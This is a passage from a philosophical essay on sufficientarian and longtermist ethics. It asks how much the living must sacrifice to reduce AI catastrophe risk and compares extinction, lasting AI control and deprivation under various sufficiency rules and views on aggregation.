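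On the strictest answer, the priority applies whenever the probability of the bad outcome is above zero. Huemer thinks this makes a theory absurdly demanding, because almost every act has some tiny chance of leading to almost anything. On the most lenient answer, the priority applies only when the bad outcome is certain. Nobody will ever be certain that an AI project will cause lasting deprivation, so the priority would never affect a decision about AI. The remaining answer is to choose a cutoff and apply the priority only to probabilities above it.

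The strict answer can't be expressed by giving deprivation infinite weight, because every nonzero risk of deprivation would then be equally bad. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor who can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs, which carry a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing the patient. If death has infinite weight, the three drugs come out equally bad, since infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. In the same way, a 1% risk of lasting deprivation would be no worse than a 0.9% risk, and the living would have no reason to sacrifice anything to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.9%.

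A better method is to give each option two scores, one for expected deprivation and one for expected comfort, and to compare comfort only if the deprivation scores are equal. Smith credits the idea of using several scores to Chad Lee-Stronach, who argues in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. With two scores, a 0.9% risk is better than a 1% risk, however much comfort is lost in reducing it.

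### From 1% to 0.9%

Suppose that a rich society has 100 million members, each with a lifetime welfare of 200, and that the sufficiency threshold is 50. The society can lower the chance of lasting deprivation from 1% to 0.9%, but only by giving up all income above what its members need to have enough, which would reduce each member's welfare to 50. Ten billion people will live in the next century whatever happens, and their welfare will be 30 if lasting deprivation occurs and 200 if it doesn't.

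The reduction spares 10 million people from deprivation in expectation (0.1% of ten billion). Each of them gains 20 units below the threshold and 150 above it. The totals are:

- gain below the threshold: 10 million × 20 = 200 million units
- gain above the threshold: 10 million × 150 = 1.5 billion units
- loss to the living, all above the threshold: 100 million × 150 = 15 billion units

A strong sufficientarian who counts every risk can consider only the first line, so they must require the sacrifice. They would have to require it even if the reduction were one in a trillion, which would spare a hundredth of a person in expectation.

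One reduction in risk would not fulfil the duty. If the society could buy it with half its surplus, it would have to spend the other half on the next reduction. It could stop early only if further spending would not make deprivation less likely, which is hard to imagine when pandemics and wars could also impoverish future people. So the society would have to keep spending until the living were down to their own threshold.

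The duty may even require pushing the living below the threshold. Suppose another risk reduction of the same size would lower every living person from 50 to 49. This would add 100 million units of shortfall now and remove 200 million in expectation later, so the shortfall rule favours it. A sufficientarian who wants the living to keep enough must therefore give them a separate right to it. Lexical priority does not give them this right, because it protects both the living and future people who would fall below the threshold.

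But many people lack enough today, and their shortfalls have the same priority. If the society's surplus could lift 20 million poor people from 30 to 50, it would remove 400 million units of shortfall, twice as much as the AI project removes in expectation. Strong sufficientarianism could then require the society to give up an enormous amount without spending any of it on AI safety.

### Too much for too little

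Knight argues that lexical priority makes sufficientarianism excessive in four ways. The threshold in these examples is 100.

| What lexical priority overrides | Option it rejects | Option it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | One person at 200, one at 99 | Both at 100 |
| Number of people who benefit | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility and desert | "Saints" at 200, "sinners" at 99 | Saints at 100, sinners at 200 |
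| Distribution above the threshold | Three people at 200, 200 and 99 | The same three at 300, 100 and 100 |

The saints deserve 200 because they work hard at useful jobs, and the sinners deserve 90 because they waste their talents or, in a more extreme version, burn down their own houses. Lexical priority still requires halving what the saints have and giving the sinners more than twice what they deserve, so that nobody is one unit short.

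The objections about size and number apply directly to the society that gives up everything for a one-in-a-trillion reduction. The other two matter when deciding who should pay. Suppose that the owners of reckless AI companies would cooperate with safety measures only if they could keep their fortunes, and that this would make deprivation very slightly less likely than taxing them would. Lexical priority would then let the owners keep their money while people who did nothing to create the danger paid for the measures.

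Knight argues that Crisp's exemption for trivial benefits does not avoid such results, because a benefit can be barely nontrivial. A tiny increase in size could make a trivial benefit nontrivial, and it would go from counting for almost nothing to outweighing any amount of benefit above the threshold.

These examples are convincing against absolute priority, but they are chosen to make the shortfall look small, since a person at 99 is hardly deprived. If the person were at 5, in constant pain and hunger, many people would accept a large loss of comfort for everyone else. So there is still a case for giving deep shortfalls a great deal of weight. That case is weaker when the benefit is uncertain, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing someone's misery is very little to gain in exchange for a whole society's comfort.

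### Weighing shortfalls against comfort

Knight prefers to repair the theory by giving well-being below the threshold weighted rather than lexical priority, but this works only with a suitable weight. If the threshold is 100 and a unit below it counts 101 times as much as a unit above it, two people at 100 score 20,200, while one person at 200 and another at 99 score 20,199. The repaired theory then still favors the first outcome, which is the verdict it was supposed to avoid. A weight of 99 would make it favor the second outcome.

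In the AI example, the sacrifice is required if the weight is above 67.5, so the living must give up everything above the threshold at a weight of 101 but may refuse at 50. These figures assume that the tyranny lasts one century. If it lasts ten, with ten billion people in each, the expected gain above the threshold rises to 15 billion units, which equals the entire loss to the living, and the expected gain below the threshold adds another 2 billion. The sacrifice would then be justified with no special weight for deprivation. Weighted priority therefore puts no fixed limit on sacrifice, and when enough generations are at stake it can require as much as aggregative longtermism does.

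Meyer and Stelzer (2018), in *Risk-Averse Sufficientarianism*, combine the weighted view with risk aversion because the living often expose future people to risks of rights violations. Stelzer (2018), in *Climate Change Induced Risk Imposition*, uses the example of spraying particles into the stratosphere to counteract warming, and finds that this approach is promising but has problems. More caution about future deprivation would normally require the living to give up more.

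Timmer has the opposite worry, that weighted priority protects the deprived too little, because small benefits to enough affluent people can still outweigh the claims of the deprived. Timmer therefore uses two thresholds and gives lexical priority only to the deprived over the affluent.

Timmer illustrates this with a deprivation threshold of 10 and an affluence threshold of 100. It would be wrong to keep billions of people at 10 to lift one person from 9 to 10 if those billions could instead live very well, because much of their gain would fall between the thresholds, where the number of people who benefit matters. But if keeping the billions at exactly 100, rather than far above it, would lift the one person to 10, they must stay at 100. Timmer thinks this implication is worth accepting, and also accepts that a tiny difference in welfare near either threshold can change the kind of priority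 someone gets.

If the affluence threshold in the AI example is 150, the society must give up the top 50 units per person for any reduction in the risk, however small. Whether it must give up the other 100 depends on the weighing. This improves on strong sufficientarianism, which requires giving up everything above 50 for any reduction, but a tiny reduction can still require people to give up all their luxuries.

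The view may also rank policies in a circle. Suppose a government must choose one of three policies, each of which helps a different generation. Rescue lifts one person from 9 to 10, Middle benefits millions of people between the thresholds, and Luxury benefits billions of affluent people. If the gains are large enough, Middle is better than Rescue and Luxury is better than Middle, but Rescue is always better than Luxury. The government would then need another rule to choose among them.

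Timmer concedes that the view is more demanding than theories that accept the negative thesis, on which no principles of justice apply above the threshold. Because affluent people can still have claims to more, the living might have to save for well-off descendants until they themselves fall to the deprivation threshold. But Timmer argues that limiting demands is the wrong reason to adopt the negative thesis. Anyone who thinks that benefits above the threshold matter to justice can't adopt it merely to make justice less demanding. The thesis also isn't enough to limit demands under risk. In the AI example, the strong sufficientarian has no principles above the threshold but still requires the living to give up everything they have above it.

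### Ignoring very small probabilities

A risk cutoff can permit each of several acts but forbid doing all of them, even though it seems a natural way to avoid absurd sacrifices. Suppose people may ignore any risk of lasting deprivation below 0.1%, and twenty companies each want to release an AI system that carries an independent risk of 0.09%. The benefits of each release can justify it, because its risk is below the cutoff. But together the twenty releases carry a risk of about 1.8%, which is far above the cutoff, so the companies may not make them all. Huemer finds this paradoxical and gives the example of criminal courts. However high the standard of proof in each trial, a system that holds enough trials will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

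For AI, it is sensible to apply the cutoff to the total risk and have a regulator divide the permitted amount among companies. Applying it to the effect of each safety project would be a mistake, because the living could then dismiss a project that lowers the risk by one in 100,000 as negligible, even if a thousand such projects would together remove the whole 1%.

Smith offers another test, which allows people to ignore a sufficiently abnormal outcome regardless of its probability. This test is hard to apply to AI because nobody has enough experience of superintelligence to know what would be normal.

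Even a well-designed cutoff limits how much safety the living must secure, when it should limit how much they must sacrifice for it. With a cutoff of 0.1%, the society facing a 1% risk must keep making sacrifices until the risk is ten times lower, and it may fall to its own sufficiency threshold long before that.

### A precedent from climate change

Climate ethics has a worked example of giving up luxuries because future people might otherwise lack necessities. Humanity can emit about 1,150 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 2°C. At current rates, it would emit that much in less than thirty years. *Emissions Sufficientarianism* (Duus-Otterstrom, 2024) argues that people may now emit greenhouse gases only when this is necessary for someone to have enough, and that all other avoidable emissions are wrong.

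The argument rests on uncertainty about how long people will need fossil fuels to meet their basic needs. If the living use up the safe margin for emissions on luxuries, later generations may have to choose between going without necessities and causing very dangerous warming. Duus-Otterstrom holds that imposing this risk for inessential reasons is wrong, even if clean energy arrives quickly and nobody ever faces that choice. The living should therefore plan for a pessimistic scenario instead of the most likely one. They need not always plan for the worst case, because that might have forbidden every luxury emission since people first suspected they were warming the planet.

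Two limits keep this from becoming absurd. No generation has to give up its own sufficiency, and once it is virtually certain that the world will meet a suitable climate target, a tiny remaining risk is no reason to forbid luxuries. Duus-Otterstrom also notes that lowering the threshold can increase the sacrifice required of the living. If enough means a comfortable life, they have to give up only luxuries, but if it means barely scraping by, they have to give up much more. A low threshold reduces what future people can claim, but it also lowers the floor that protects the living.

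The argument applies well to restraint in AI development, because a company that risks other people's necessities to build a better advertising system has only an inessential reason for doing so. It applies less well to spending. A long-haul holiday uses up part of the margin for safe emissions, but it doesn't make AI more dangerous, and giving it up reduces AI risk only if the money then pays for safety work that succeeds. The climate case therefore supports slowing inessential AI development more strongly than it supports taxing away every luxury.

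A sufficientarian limit becomes harder to apply when people need the risky activity to have enough. Duus-Otterstrom imagines a group who must emit to have enough, although their emissions will push the climate past a dangerous tipping point. A sufficientarian can say that the group's right to emit does not hold in extreme cases, or when many more people would fall short as a result. A child who will die of malaria unless AI produces a new drug soon could be in a similar position. If the number of people affected can override the group's right, it could override the child's too, and the right to have enough is then less secure than it first appears.

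### Who pays?

Asking each generation to bear only its fair share of the burden might also limit sacrifice. This helps little if the dangerous period for AI falls within one or two generations, because people born later cannot act in time. But later generations can still bear part of the cost, since the living could pay for safety by investing less in roads and factories instead of consuming less. If all goes well, their descendants will be somewhat less rich but still have more than enough, so a sufficientarian cannot object. The living would only have to preserve whatever people would need if things went badly.

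Fair shares also seem a weak excuse when serious harm is at stake. In another of Duus-Otterstrom's cases, a group who have emitted almost nothing in the past want to emit enough for an affluent lifestyle, which would push the climate past the tipping point. This would be wrong even though they are well within their fair share. By the same reasoning, a country that has never built a dangerous AI system is not entitled to build one. Other people's excessive emissions don't justify one's own either, unless holding back would be pointless. That exception matters a great deal for AI, because a company may believe that a rival will build the same system anyway.

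Within a generation, the negative thesis gives no reason to charge billionaires rather than people who barely have enough, if everyone will still have enough afterwards. Robert Huseby points out that it does not even give a reason to spare the poorer group by pressing a button that costs nothing (in Mosquera and Torpman 2024, *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*).

One reply is that people who barely have enough could easily fall below the threshold. Huseby answers that this hardly applies if the threshold is 10 and the two groups start at 19 and 30, yet it still seems wrong to burden the poorer group. He therefore redefines the negative thesis to state only that people below the threshold have absolute priority over people above it, which leaves room for equality or priority among those who have enough. The rich would then pay first for a flood wall or for AI safety.

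Giving priority to the worse off above the threshold divides the burden more fairly, but it could also increase the total burden. If that priority also applies between generations, future people who have enough may again have claims against the living, and if there are enough of these people, their claims could be overwhelming. A sufficientarian can avoid this by applying the priority only when dividing burdens among people alive at the same time.

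### Where the sacrifice stops

The versions differ greatly in what they would ask of a society facing a 1% risk of lasting deprivation.

| Version | Where the living may stop |
|---|---|
| Counts only the most likely future | Almost at once, if growth is likely to continue |
| Lexical priority, every risk counts | At their own threshold, if they have a separate right to enough; otherwise possibly below it |
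| Lexical priority with a cutoff | When the risk falls below the cutoff, or at their own threshold if they reach it first |
| Weighted priority | Where further expected gains no longer outweigh the cost; lower when more future people are at risk |
| Timmer's two thresholds | At the affluence threshold if little is at stake, and lower if the weighing favours it |
| Duus-Otterstrom's precaution | When the remaining risk is tiny, or at their own threshold |

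Only the version of sufficientarianism that ignores unlikely deprivation reliably keeps the required sacrifice small, and it is the hardest to defend because it leaves unprotected the people sufficiency is supposed to protect. The other versions can all require a rich society to give up most of its luxuries if the risk is serious and money can reduce it. To let that society keep more, a sufficientarian has to add a direct limit on how much morality can require of people, such as the one Parfit suggested, and aggregative longtermists can adopt the same limit.

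## Whether extinction leaves anyone with less than enough

A person who never exists cannot have less than enough, unlike a person who lives under a permanent tyranny. A duty to secure enough for future people might therefore require large sacrifices to prevent lasting deprivation but none to prevent extinction. Whether it does depends on the sufficientarian rule, and rules with similar implications for a fixed population can have completely different implications when our choices affect the population's size.

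### Four outcomes

Suppose the threshold is 50 units of lifetime welfare, and eight billion people are alive now, all of whom will end up at 60 if nothing cuts their lives short. AI could lead to any of these outcomes:

- Births end. Everyone alive ends up at 60, and nobody has any more children.
- Everyone dies. An AI system suddenly kills everyone. The older half have already reached 60, but the younger half have reached only 30.
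- Lasting AI control. People alive now end up at 60. A trillion people follow them, 900 billion at 30 and 100 billion at 60.
- Long good future. People alive now end up at 60. A trillion people follow them, 999 billion at 100 and one billion at 40.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone that having children is wrong, after which humanity dies out over 120 years.

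| Outcome | People with enough | Share with enough | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births end | 8 billion | 100% | 0 |
| Everyone dies | 4 billion | 50% | 80 billion |
| Lasting AI control | 108 billion | 10.7% | 18 trillion |
| Long good future | 1,007 billion | 99.9% | 10 billion |

Under the shortfall rule, an end to births is the best outcome. The long good future contains almost a trillion excellent lives, but it is worse because a billion people in it have less than enough. Kyllönen explains in *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics* that, on this kind of view, a life below the threshold makes a population worse and a life above it adds nothing. An empty future is therefore better than any future in which even one person has less than enough.

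If the good future lasted ten times as long, with the same share of people at 40, its total shortfall would be 100 billion, and killing everyone alive would be better under the shortfall rule. It would also be better than the good future at its original length if that future carried a 0.4% risk of turning into lasting AI control, since the expected shortfall would be about 82 billion. Anyone who uses the shortfall rule needs a separate prohibition on killing.

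Kyllönen discusses two objections of this kind, which Robert Huseby raised and then tried to answer. Both compare billions of people whose lives are full of joy with two lizards basking happily in the sun. Sufficientarianism implies that the two populations are equally good if everyone has enough, and that the lizards are better if one person falls slightly short. Huseby replies that adding up welfare has worse implications, since enough lives that are barely worth living, together with a good deal of misery, can then outweigh a population in which everyone does very well. Kyllönen adds that the practical lesson is to help the person who falls short, not to praise the lizards. This is sensible advice when the population is settled but less useful for AI risk, where part of the decision is how much to pay so that there will be a population.

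Some philosophers accept that an empty world would be best. Simon Knutsson thinks that zero is the best possible population size, because adding beings never in itself makes things better and happiness cannot make up for suffering. The antinatalist position that Roberts (2025) describes in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* makes extinction obligatory even if everyone it prevented from existing would have been happy. The shortfall rule is less extreme, since it implies that if all trillion future people had enough, their existence would be neither better nor worse than an end to births.

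The headcount rule reverses the ranking and puts the long good future far ahead. Under this rule, lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth about as much as lifting 100 million people out of deprivation. This is very close to the longtermist demand for a large population, except that it makes no difference whether future people are at 51 or 200. The headcount rule also ranks lasting AI control above an end to births, because 108 billion people would have enough under AI control and only eight billion would if births ended, even though AI control would leave another 900 billion deprived.

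A sufficientarian could try to avoid this by minimising the number of people who lack enough. For a fixed population, that is the same as maximising the number who have enough. When the population can change, the two aims differ, and minimising the number who lack enough again makes an end to births the best outcome.

Maximising the share of people with enough also favours an end to births, because 100% of people would then have enough, compared with 99.9% in the good future. If everyone in the good future had enough, this standard would rank the two outcomes equally, along with a future containing only ten people who all had enough. A society could also raise the share by creating more well-off people, without helping anyone who is deprived.

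All these rules rank whole populations, whereas many sufficientarians have in mind a conditional duty to ensure that if people exist, they have enough. Similarly, people ought to keep the promises they make, but they don't have to make promises just so that they can keep them. Prospective parents' duties to their children work the same way.

Under lasting AI control, a new child would have a 90% chance of having less than enough, so the conditional duty would require people to stop having children. In the long good future the chance is 0.1%, which is probably low enough for Schuppert's standard that future people should be extremely likely to meet their needs. But because the duty applies only if there are people, it gives nobody a reason to prefer the good future to an end to births. This version of the duty fits best with the threshold conception of harm, and any argument that extinction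 is bad would have to rest on other moral principles.

### Critical-level sufficientarianism

A few economists have tried to give good lives some weight without giving up the priority of deprivation. Kamaga, Cato and Bossert (2021), in *Critical-level Sufficientarianism*, base their theory on how far each person is above or below the threshold. If t is the threshold and uᵢ is the lifetime welfare of person i, each population gets two scores:

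deprivation score = the sum of g(uᵢ) − g(t) for everyone below t

surplus score = the sum of g(uᵢ) − g(t) for everyone at or above t

The function g converts welfare into moral value. It always rises with welfare, and below the threshold it rises faster the worse off a person is, so helping the worst off counts for more. A population's deprivation score is zero if nobody is below the threshold, and each person below it makes the score more negative. The population with the higher deprivation score is better, and surplus scores matter only when the deprivation scores are equal.

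Suppose for simplicity that g leaves welfare unchanged. The surplus score is then 80 billion if births end and about 50 trillion in the long good future. But the deprivation score is 0 if births end and −10 billion in the long good future, so an end to births is still better. If the billion people at 40 were raised to the threshold, the deprivation scores would be equal and the long good future would be far better. But if even one person in that future were then at 49, an end to births would be better again.

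So the theory, unlike the shortfall rule, can explain why a flourishing future is better than none, but only if no one in that future is ever deprived. Among a trillion people, someone almost certainly would be.

The critical level is the level of welfare at which adding a person makes a population neither better nor worse. In the formula above it equals the threshold, but *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) allows it to be higher. If the threshold is 50 and the critical level is 80, adding a trillion people at 60 makes the world worse, although they all have enough. Extinction would then be better than that future, which most sufficientarians would regard as a complete success.

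They also prove, given a few other assumptions, that the critical level cannot be lower than the threshold. Suppose the critical level were 40. Adding a person at 45 would then be an improvement below the threshold, and such improvements have absolute priority over improvements above it. A world with this person at 45 would therefore be better than one with the same person at 60, which is absurd, since that person would be worse off and nobody else would gain.

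Another difficulty is the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are worse than nothing than people whose lives are worth living. If the threshold is 50 and every missing unit counts equally, adding one person at −100 creates a shortfall of 150, while adding ten people at 30 creates a shortfall of 200, so adding the person in agony is better. Bossert and colleagues show that their theory can avoid both this and the repugnant conclusion, but only if the threshold is zero, where a life is no better than having no experiences, and the critical level is above zero. Such a theory is much more favorable to human survival, because only lives worse than nothing get absolute priority. But it sets "enough" so low that a hungry person whose life is barely worth living would already have it.

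### Is an early death a failure to have enough?

An AI catastrophe that ended humanity by force would also kill everyone alive. In the table, half of them count as falling short because they die with a lifetime welfare of 30, but this depends on measuring welfare over whole lives. If a sufficientarian asked only whether people had enough at each moment, a healthy person who died instantly would never fall short, and killing everyone this way would cause no deprivation. By the same reasoning, a famine would reduce deprivation by killing the hungry. This is a very good reason to count survival among the things people need enough of.

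It also matters how early someone dies. In *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, Benbaji considers two people who cannot reach the threshold, one who dies painfully at ten and another who dies quickly and painlessly at twenty. A crude sufficientarian, who asks only whether people have enough, would be indifferent between these deaths, and Benbaji rejects this version of the view. The shortfall rule avoids that indifference because, under it, ten more years of life can count as a smaller shortfall.

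By Crisp's standard of eighty good years, a 30-year-old killed by an AI system falls fifty years short, a 70-year-old may fall ten years short, and an 85-year-old may not fall short at all. These differences seem reasonable, but it would be monstrous to conclude that nobody has a complaint if an AI system kills the 85-year-old. An ordinary right not to be killed explains that complaint much better than sufficiency does.

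But if early death counts as a shortfall, strong sufficientarians must give preventing it the same priority as ending poverty. In this example, lowering the probability that AI kills everyone by one percentage point removes 800 million units of expected shortfall, as much as lifting 40 million people from 30 to 50. So sufficientarians have a serious reason to pay for AI safety even if they think unborn people have no claim to exist. This reason depends only on the people alive when the catastrophe comes, so it is equally strong whether humanity would otherwise have lasted a thousand years or a billion.

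### Reasons that do not count unborn lives

Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths the process involves, so a voluntary end to births need not be bad. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is an additional loss. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though most also think killing everyone would be terribly wrong.

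Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war destroys everything that could have come later. On an equivalence view, killing the last 1% is bad only because those people die. Sufficientarians can belong to any of Torres's three groups. The conditional duty fits an equivalence view, and the headcount rule leads to a further-loss view. Anyone who followed the shortfall rule consistently would have to prefer an empty world to any realistic future.

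Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends an equivalence view on contractualist grounds. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, destroy rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She accepts only the last two, since only these give an actual person grounds to reject a principle that permits extinction. She would see nothing wrong with extinction if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result.

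In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick, who both deny that preventing good lives from beginning makes extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that possible people may have a claim to exist. Even if they do, that claim seems weaker than a poor person's claim to be lifted out of poverty.

Frick also wants humanity to survive because he thinks it is valuable in itself. Samuel Scheffler's reason is similar but starts from what people already value. He thinks valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. So someone who loves music or friendship has reason to be dismayed if extinction would end either, even if no unborn person has a complaint. Torres lists other losses, such as unfinished scientific projects.

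The prospect of extinction could also harm people who are still alive. Scheffler expects many of them to become despondent and detached from things that give their lives value. Torres points out that they could no longer comfort each other by saying it's not the end of the world. The last generation might also grow old with nobody to look after them. The antinatalist David Benatar thinks their lives could be so miserable that creating some new people to make the decline more gradual might be justified. If even a billion of the people now alive ended up at 40, the end of births would produce as large a shortfall as the long good future. But a sudden, unexpected catastrophe would cause no such despair, so this reason applies mainly to slow or predictable extinctions.

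These are better reasons to preserve humanity than any in the sufficiency rules, but they do not support unlimited spending. Ten million people might be enough to keep music, science and friendship going, so someone who wants these to last need not pay for a galaxy full of people. A strong sufficientarian also has to give deprivation priority only among claims of justice. If deprivation took priority over every kind of value, the prospect of one deprived future person would outweigh all the music and science humanity might produce.

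It can also be unclear what has to survive. Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways without clear agreement. Bostrom defines it as Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include a superintelligence that had killed every human being. Someone who loves music might find some consolation if such a system kept composing, but the people it killed would still have died early.

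### Can the living wrong people who do not exist yet?

In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) argues that people alive now can have duties to people in the distant future. Suppose the living could limit climate change but spend the money on trivial benefits for themselves. A century later another generation solves the problem, so people living two thousand years from now suffer no harm. Floris thinks the living still wronged those people by ignoring their claims when making the decision. If this is right, a company that risks everyone's future by releasing a dangerous AI system wrongs future people even if no harm results.

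According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who do not yet exist can be wronged because they will have rights when they exist, and present acts can violate those rights. Floris objects that this does not explain cases where, by luck, the later violation never happens. He argues that future people already have moral status as "expected persons", persons who are sufficiently likely to exist. He points out that people can respect the wishes of the dead for the dead person's sake, so someone need not exist now to have claims on the living.

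However, Floris gives expected persons a lower status than people alive now. Being an expected person matters only because being a person matters, just as an opportunity to educate children is valuable only because educating them is. Present people therefore come first when equally weighty interests conflict. If the same money could either protect distant future people from the worst of climate change or feed people who are malnourished today, it should go to the malnourished. But severe harm to future people can outweigh trivial benefits to the living. Floris concludes that the long-term future can be a key moral priority, but rejects the strong longtermist view that it is the most important one.

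The inference to a lower status is open to doubt. Someone who lives under a tyranny in 2400 will be a full person while they suffer, and people today can already account for the chance that this person never exists by multiplying the harm by its probability. On Floris's view, the suffering counts for less even if the person is almost certain to exist. He also does not say how much less, so a government could not use his view to decide how to divide a budget between reducing malnutrition today and preventing AI tyranny later.

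It also does not clearly give anyone a claim to be born. Floris distinguishes expected persons from merely possible persons, who never exist. If the living choose to end births, they remove the probability that gives expected persons their status. His argument gives a much stronger reason to protect probable future people from lasting AI control than to make sure that they exist.

### Which AI risks matter most

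Compared with the long good future, lasting AI control adds 17.99 trillion units of shortfall, and AI killing everyone adds 70 billion. By the shortfall rule, preventing lasting AI control is about 257 times as important as preventing extinction. Most of the difference comes from the trillion people who live under AI control. But even if AI control lasted only a century and left nine billion of ten billion people at 30, the shortfall would be 180 billion, more than twice as large as if AI killed everyone.

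A sufficientarian therefore has most reason to prevent a permanent tyranny, whether an AI system rules or a government uses AI to stay in power. A collapse that leaves the survivors' descendants at subsistence level for centuries is bad for the same reason. Catastrophes that kill people alive today also matter, especially when the victims are young or poor. A painless and voluntary end to births matters least, unless one adds something like Scheffler's reasons. If AI systems can have welfare, their lives could also fall below a threshold of their own, much as Kyllönen applies separate thresholds to different species. A takeover that created vast numbers of miserable AI systems could then be worse than one that created none.

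Some safety work is valuable on almost any of these views. Research that keeps powerful AI systems under human control lowers the risk of both mass death and lasting AI rule, though it does little to stop a government from abusing systems that it controls. Spreading power over advanced AI among several countries and companies, as *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends, could help prevent that abuse. The views differ more on refuges for survivors. A longtermist may think them an excellent investment, but a sufficientarian has much less reason to pay for them. If the survivors' descendants would spend centuries in deprivation, building the refuges would be a mistake under the shortfall rule.

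## Whether many small interests can outweigh a few large ones

Under the shortfall rule, lasting AI control is far worse than extinction because the rule adds up the shortfalls of a trillion people. Longtermists also rely on the total welfare of everyone who may ever live. Many philosophers doubt that such totals determine what people owe one another, especially when each person has little at stake.

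*If Contractualism, Then AMF*, from Rethink Priorities, retells T. M. Scanlon's best-known example. During the World Cup final, a technician called Jones touches exposed wires in the transmitter room and cannot escape the painful electric shocks. Someone could rescue him by switching off the equipment, but viewers around the world would then miss ten minutes of the match. Scanlon thinks the rescuer ought to switch it off however many people are watching. No viewer would lose more than ten minutes of football, and nobody would experience the viewers' combined disappointment.

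People who agree about Jones can still add up claims in other cases. On a partially aggregative view, also called limited aggregation, a claim counts only if it is large enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Saving ten people from quadriplegia can then be more important than saving one person from death, but no number of headaches can outweigh a death. A non-aggregative view never adds up claims and usually favours the person with the strongest claim.

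### Small interests and interests above the threshold

Limited aggregation is easy to confuse with sufficiency because both let some interests count for less than others. But limited aggregation depends on how much a person stands to gain or lose compared with someone else, not on how well off that person is, as sufficiency does. Under limited aggregation, a beggar's headache is a small interest and a millionaire's lost leg is a large one, even though the beggar is worse off.

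Suppose the sufficiency threshold is 50 and a government must choose between two options. A strong sufficientarian who uses the shortfall rule will disagree with a partially aggregative view in each of these cases:

| Option A | Option B | Strong sufficientarian | Partially aggregative view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift one person from 10 to 50 | Give 10,000 people at 49 another 0.01 units each | B | A |
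| Stop one person from falling from 300 to 200 | Give a million people at 40 another 0.01 units each | B | A |
| Lift one person from 49 to 50 | Lift 1,000 people from 100 to 150 | A | B |

A sufficientarian who adds up shortfalls can in principle let headaches outweigh a death, as long as the people with the headaches are poor enough. Someone who accepts limited aggregation can think it matters a great deal when a rich person loses a leg. A person can also hold both views, for instance by giving more weight to losses below the threshold and then ignoring any claim that is still trivial compared with a competing claim.

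### Lisa and Sarah

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, uses two cases to argue that strong longtermism conflicts with limited aggregation.

In the first, Lisa has $1 million from a will, which she must spend on medical treatment in the United States. She can save one person's life now, or she can set up a foundation that will last for hundreds of years and treat at least a million people for minor ailments. On any view that restricts aggregation, she should save the life. Heikkinen thinks a strong longtermist must choose the foundation, because the case for strong longtermism also depends on adding up effects on an enormous number of future people.

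A longtermist could reply that the will prevents Lisa from spending the money on anything that would do much more good. Heikkinen accepts that the later version of Greaves and MacAskill's argument may not apply to Lisa. But the same problem can arise when people are free to choose any cause. A campaign to spread good values, for example, might make a vast number of future lives slightly better.

In the second case, Sarah wants to do as much good as she can with $1 million. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor families, would use it to help about a thousand households. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does fundamental research on AI, would have a tiny chance of greatly improving the lives of an extremely large number of future people. Both benefits would be large, but only the cash is certain to reach people. Heikkinen measures the strength of each person's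 claim by multiplying the benefit by the probability that the person receives it, so the poor families have much stronger claims.

He does not want certain benefits to always take priority, because we would then have to let any number of unknown people die to save one person we can identify. He therefore stipulates that the AI research would do more good in expectation, but not overwhelmingly more. This concedes a lot, because on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate for AI safety, $1 million saves a million lives in expectation. A longtermist who believes that figure can accept Heikkinen's verdict about Sarah but deny that real donors are in her position.

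### When high stakes consist of small claims

On Greaves and MacAskill's Stakes Principle, ordinary permissions give way when enough value is at stake. Heikkinen thinks the principle seems plausible only because of the examples people use to support it. It is right to lie to a murderer to save ten lives, and perhaps to kill one person to save thousands. In these examples, each person we save has at least as much to lose as the person we wrong.

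Suppose we could prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe, but only by leaving one person to die. With enough nails, the total harm we prevent would be as large as any longtermist argument requires. Yet each person we spared would avoid only a broken nail, and most people would still save the one who would otherwise die. A large total is therefore not enough to override a strong individual claim, and we also need to know how that total is divided among people.

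This is a good objection to the principle as a general rule, but it is harder to say whether it applies to AI catastrophes, which threaten people with early death and lasting misery rather than minor harms like broken nails. Heikkinen argues that the objection applies to extinction, because coming into existence is a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty. Humanity's survival would then, like Lisa's foundation, give moderate benefits to a vast number of people. But if existence is a benefit at all, eighty good years are surely worth more than an escape from poverty. The argument works better for people who deny that existence is a benefit, and they already had a reason to doubt that preventing births is a great loss.

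Heikkinen considers restricting longtermism to cases in which future people have claims of a similar size to those of the living. This restriction might shift attention from extinction to preventing extreme suffering. He thinks longtermists would do better to argue for full aggregation, because few real projects are very likely to give people in the far future a large benefit.

### Claims before and after the outcome

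Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, uses an example with five doses of a medicine to illustrate two ways the probability of helping someone can affect their claim. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five doses to survive. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease, and nobody knows which. One dose each would protect them all.

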